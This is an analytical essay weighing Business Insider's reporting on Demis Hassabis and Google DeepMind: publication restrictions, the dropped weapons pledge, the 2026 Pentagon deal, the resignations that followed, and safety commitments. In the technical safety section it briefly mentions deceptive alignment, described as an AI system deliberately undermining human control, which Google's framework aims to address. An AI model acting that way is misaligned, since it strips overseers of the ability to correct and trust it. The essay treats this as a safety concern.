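A news agency's investigation from November 2025 seems to support the opposite view. People who had worked with Hassabis told the agency that making money for Google often came second to higher-minded pursuits. DeepMind once held talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about using AI for financial trading. More than 20 researchers and engineers worked on the project, and in simulations their AI sometimes beat the market, but Hassabis was focused on other things and the work fizzled out. He also told staff to look for problems so big that solving one could win a Nobel Prize.

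These stories mostly date from before the merger, whereas Business Insider's sources described life after it. By 2025, colleagues cited Hassabis's commitment to product launches such as Nano Banana, an image editor that received 5 billion image requests. So the claim that commerce displaced research probably overstates what Hassabis wanted, but is about right for many of the people he managed.

Hassabis doesn't see the most important research and products as separate activities, according to The Next Web, but this view offers little to a scientist who joined to study proteins.

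### The publication rules

Hassabis said in 2016 that DeepMind published everything it wrote. By April 2025 that was no longer true. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025), the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists in reporting that the unit had made its vetting of papers stricter and added bureaucracy. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relayed that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing.

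Business Insider's profile came out three months later and may have relied on some of the same sources. But the Financial Times had described specific rules that anyone submitting a paper would have encountered, and seven scientists are unlikely to have invented them.

Google had an obvious commercial reason to delay publishing its research. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google had published in 2017, and Google would naturally hesitate to give away another such idea. A six-month embargo is also fairly mild, since the paper still comes out, though a competitor may have found the same thing by then.

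Some of the other decisions are harder to defend. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that the unit held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. A paper about a model's failures reveals little about how to build a better one, but it helps customers and outside safety researchers, who need to know where models go wrong.

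Hassabis defends secrecy on safety grounds. In a podcast interview recorded about a year into the Gemini project, he called openness almost always good but made an exception for technology that people could also use to do harm, including AGI. According to a listener's notes, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, he thought openness was still fine at the time but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems could act more independently. This is a good reason to withhold instructions for making something dangerous, but not to withhold an unflattering test result. The unit also seems to have tightened its rules sooner than his timetable required.

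Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules marked the end of an era of openness and that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing another AlphaFold so readily. Her company builds AI for science and benefits from other people's free research, so she had something to lose from the rules. Calling them the end of an era is also an exaggeration. Google has defended its "relentless focus on world-class research", and in its February 2025 post *Responsible AI* it counted more than 300 papers by its teams on responsibility and safety alone.

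### The weapons pledge

Google adopted its AI principles in 2018 after an employee backlash over Project Maven, a defence contract. The list, which Google still has online, named four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
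- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google said on the same page that it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Business Insider's profile dates the end of the weapons pledge to February 2024, a year too early. A note at the top of Google's page dates the update to 4 February 2025. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) also reports that an archived copy of the page still included the four exclusions on 30 January 2025. The mistake looks like a slip and doesn't affect the profile's argument, but it makes the gap between dropping the pledge and signing the Pentagon agreement look like more than two years instead of about fourteen months.

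Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* confirms that Hassabis and James Manyika wrote the February 2025 post defending the change. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that "democracies should lead". They said companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". Google would replace the four exclusions with a test of whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

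Google had already promised in 2018 to weigh benefits against risks for its AI projects in general, but it had also ruled out weapons and unlawful surveillance, however large the benefits. Outsiders can easily check a flat ban, while a company weighs benefits and risks in meetings, where people can nearly always find a benefit. Google still publishes a yearly report on how it applies the principles, and Richardson and King (2026) introduced the 2026 edition in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. But the exclusions are gone, and without them it would be hard for the company to fall short of its own principles.

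In April 2025, TIME asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use to build AGI. He said he didn't think so and told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that "Nothing's changed about our principles," though he had just said that Google had "updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous. He was right that the principles still called for weighing benefits and respecting international law. But Google had deleted two explicit promises, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing had changed.

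Hassabis also argued, more convincingly, that good AI models were by then available for anyone to download, so Google's refusal to sell its own would not keep AI away from armies. He said the unit would focus its custom work on fields where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and called helping there a moral duty. The availability of free models means that a refusal would achieve less than it once would have, but it could still achieve something, because an army that could make do with a free model would have no need to buy Google's.

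### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

According to a summary by Claw Times, Business Insider obtained a recording of a January 2026 staff meeting at which Hassabis was still "very comfortable" with Google's approach and said that "it's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments". TelecomLive's *As Google strengthens partnership with Pentagon* relayed a statement by Tom Lue, the unit's vice president of global affairs, that the unit would be "leaning more" into national security contracts. The recording makes this some of the best-sourced material in Business Insider's coverage of Hassabis, since a recording is much stronger evidence than an employee's memory of a meeting.

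In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, Nolan reported. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so Google knew it might also be penalized if it refused.

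The dispute was mostly about the word "lawful". Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, explained in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that a great deal of mass surveillance is legal because legislators wrote the surveillance laws before AI could sift through huge amounts of personal data. Autonomous weapons can be legal too, so a promise to obey the law rules out very little of what worried the staff.

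There is something odd about a company's engineers deciding what a democracy's army may do, so Hassabis's point about elected governments deserves an answer. But a supplier that declines a contract doesn't stop a government from making policy. "Any lawful purpose" also goes well beyond the cyber defence and biosecurity that Hassabis had described to TIME a year earlier. Under its 2018 principles, Google could probably have sold Gemini to the Pentagon for many uses, but it could hardly have agreed to these terms unless they excluded weapons.

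More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May some London staff began campaigning for a union, which Nolan traces to the removal of the weapons pledge. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

Turner resigned in June. He had written a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use, and sent it to Hassabis, who told him to pass it to two senior policy staff. Turner says they did nothing with it until Google signed. He also pointed out that Hassabis, Jeff Dean and DeepMind had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. That pledge was separate from Google's principles, so Google's update didn't release them from it. A buyer with no contractual limit on weapons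 is free to use the model in one, though Google might answer that selling a general-purpose model is not support for a weapon.

Like any resignation essay, Turner's account is one-sided, but he signed it, gave dates, and described messages that Google could produce if he had misrepresented them.

Others left as well. René Mayrhofer, a Google director, called himself a pacifist and complained that nobody inside the company was debating the agreement, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The BBC spoke that month to several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were leaving, according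 to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Only a tiny share of the unit's staff are known to have resigned over the issue. Staff with visas, mortgages or unvested shares may stay even if they object just as strongly, so the letter and the union campaign are better guides to how many were unhappy.

### Technical safety

Business Insider's reporting on safety mainly covers military use, openness and Hassabis's calls for international cooperation, with little on the teams that try to keep AI systems under control. Turner and Liguori both resigned over what customers might do with the technology, so their departures don't add information about those teams. The unit's own documents show that it had not given up on safety research, though a reader of the coverage could easily think it had.

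The main safety procedures are in the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google introduced in 2024 to test its most advanced models for dangerous abilities and decide how to respond. According to Google's summary, the February 2025 revision recommended stronger security where the theft of a model would do the most damage. It also set out a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous abilities in models that Google releases, and dealt with deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google said it had applied the framework to Gemini 2.0.

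In April 2025 Google DeepMind released a 145-page paper on AGI, warning of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity", according to Fortune. The unit's publication rules, which the Financial Times reported on the same week, did not stop it from publishing at length on the most alarming risks of its own technology.

Its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring was much less reassuring. At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). One AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

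Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The public had the model for three weeks before outsiders could read anything about the tests, though Google had already announced that the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins". This is the clearest case of a commercial release getting ahead of a safety commitment, and anyone could confirm it without an inside source. Google DeepMind's reply may well be true, and the delay doesn't mean the model was dangerous.

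### The argument for staying at the forefront

One of Business Insider's sources defended the race for better models by arguing that a lab has to be at the forefront to influence safety. The reasoning is that someone will build AGI whether or not Google does. The leading labs will decide which precautions become normal, and governments will listen to them. If a careful lab drops out, less careful ones will make those decisions.

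But every lab can reason this way. If each believes it is the most responsible, each thinks it has a duty to stay ahead, and they push one another to move faster and leave less time for precautions. An engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race". Liguori wrote in a resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in today's world would "definitely be a net evil". Hassabis himself worries about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

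Around 2019, according to the November 2025 investigation, OpenAI's leaders proposed that if either OpenAI or DeepMind came close to AGI, it would tell the other and the two would work together, so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to go ahead alone. OpenAI was the smaller lab and had plenty to gain from such a deal, so he may have had good reasons to distrust it. Still, his refusal is in tension with his later statement to Perrigo that cooperation between countries and companies was what kept him up at night.

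Being ahead only helps safety if the lab uses its position to that end, even when doing so costs money. Google's record here is poor. It considered Gemini 2.5 Pro the best model available, but was late with the safety report. When the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic, Google signed with the Pentagon, although a refusal would have had real influence.

Hassabis has since asked governments for rules that would bind everyone, which is a more promising way out of the race than hoping the right lab wins. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body for the most advanced AI. Some critics thought the proposal was far too weak. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Connor Leahy objected to giving the industry regulatory power and called for a ban on superintelligence instead. Another commenter asked whether a company could avoid oversight by using a model only internally.

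Google's flagship model was already late when Hassabis made his proposal, and people on all sides took the proposal seriously enough to argue about it. His influence then seems to have come at least as much from AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize as from Gemini's place in the rankings.
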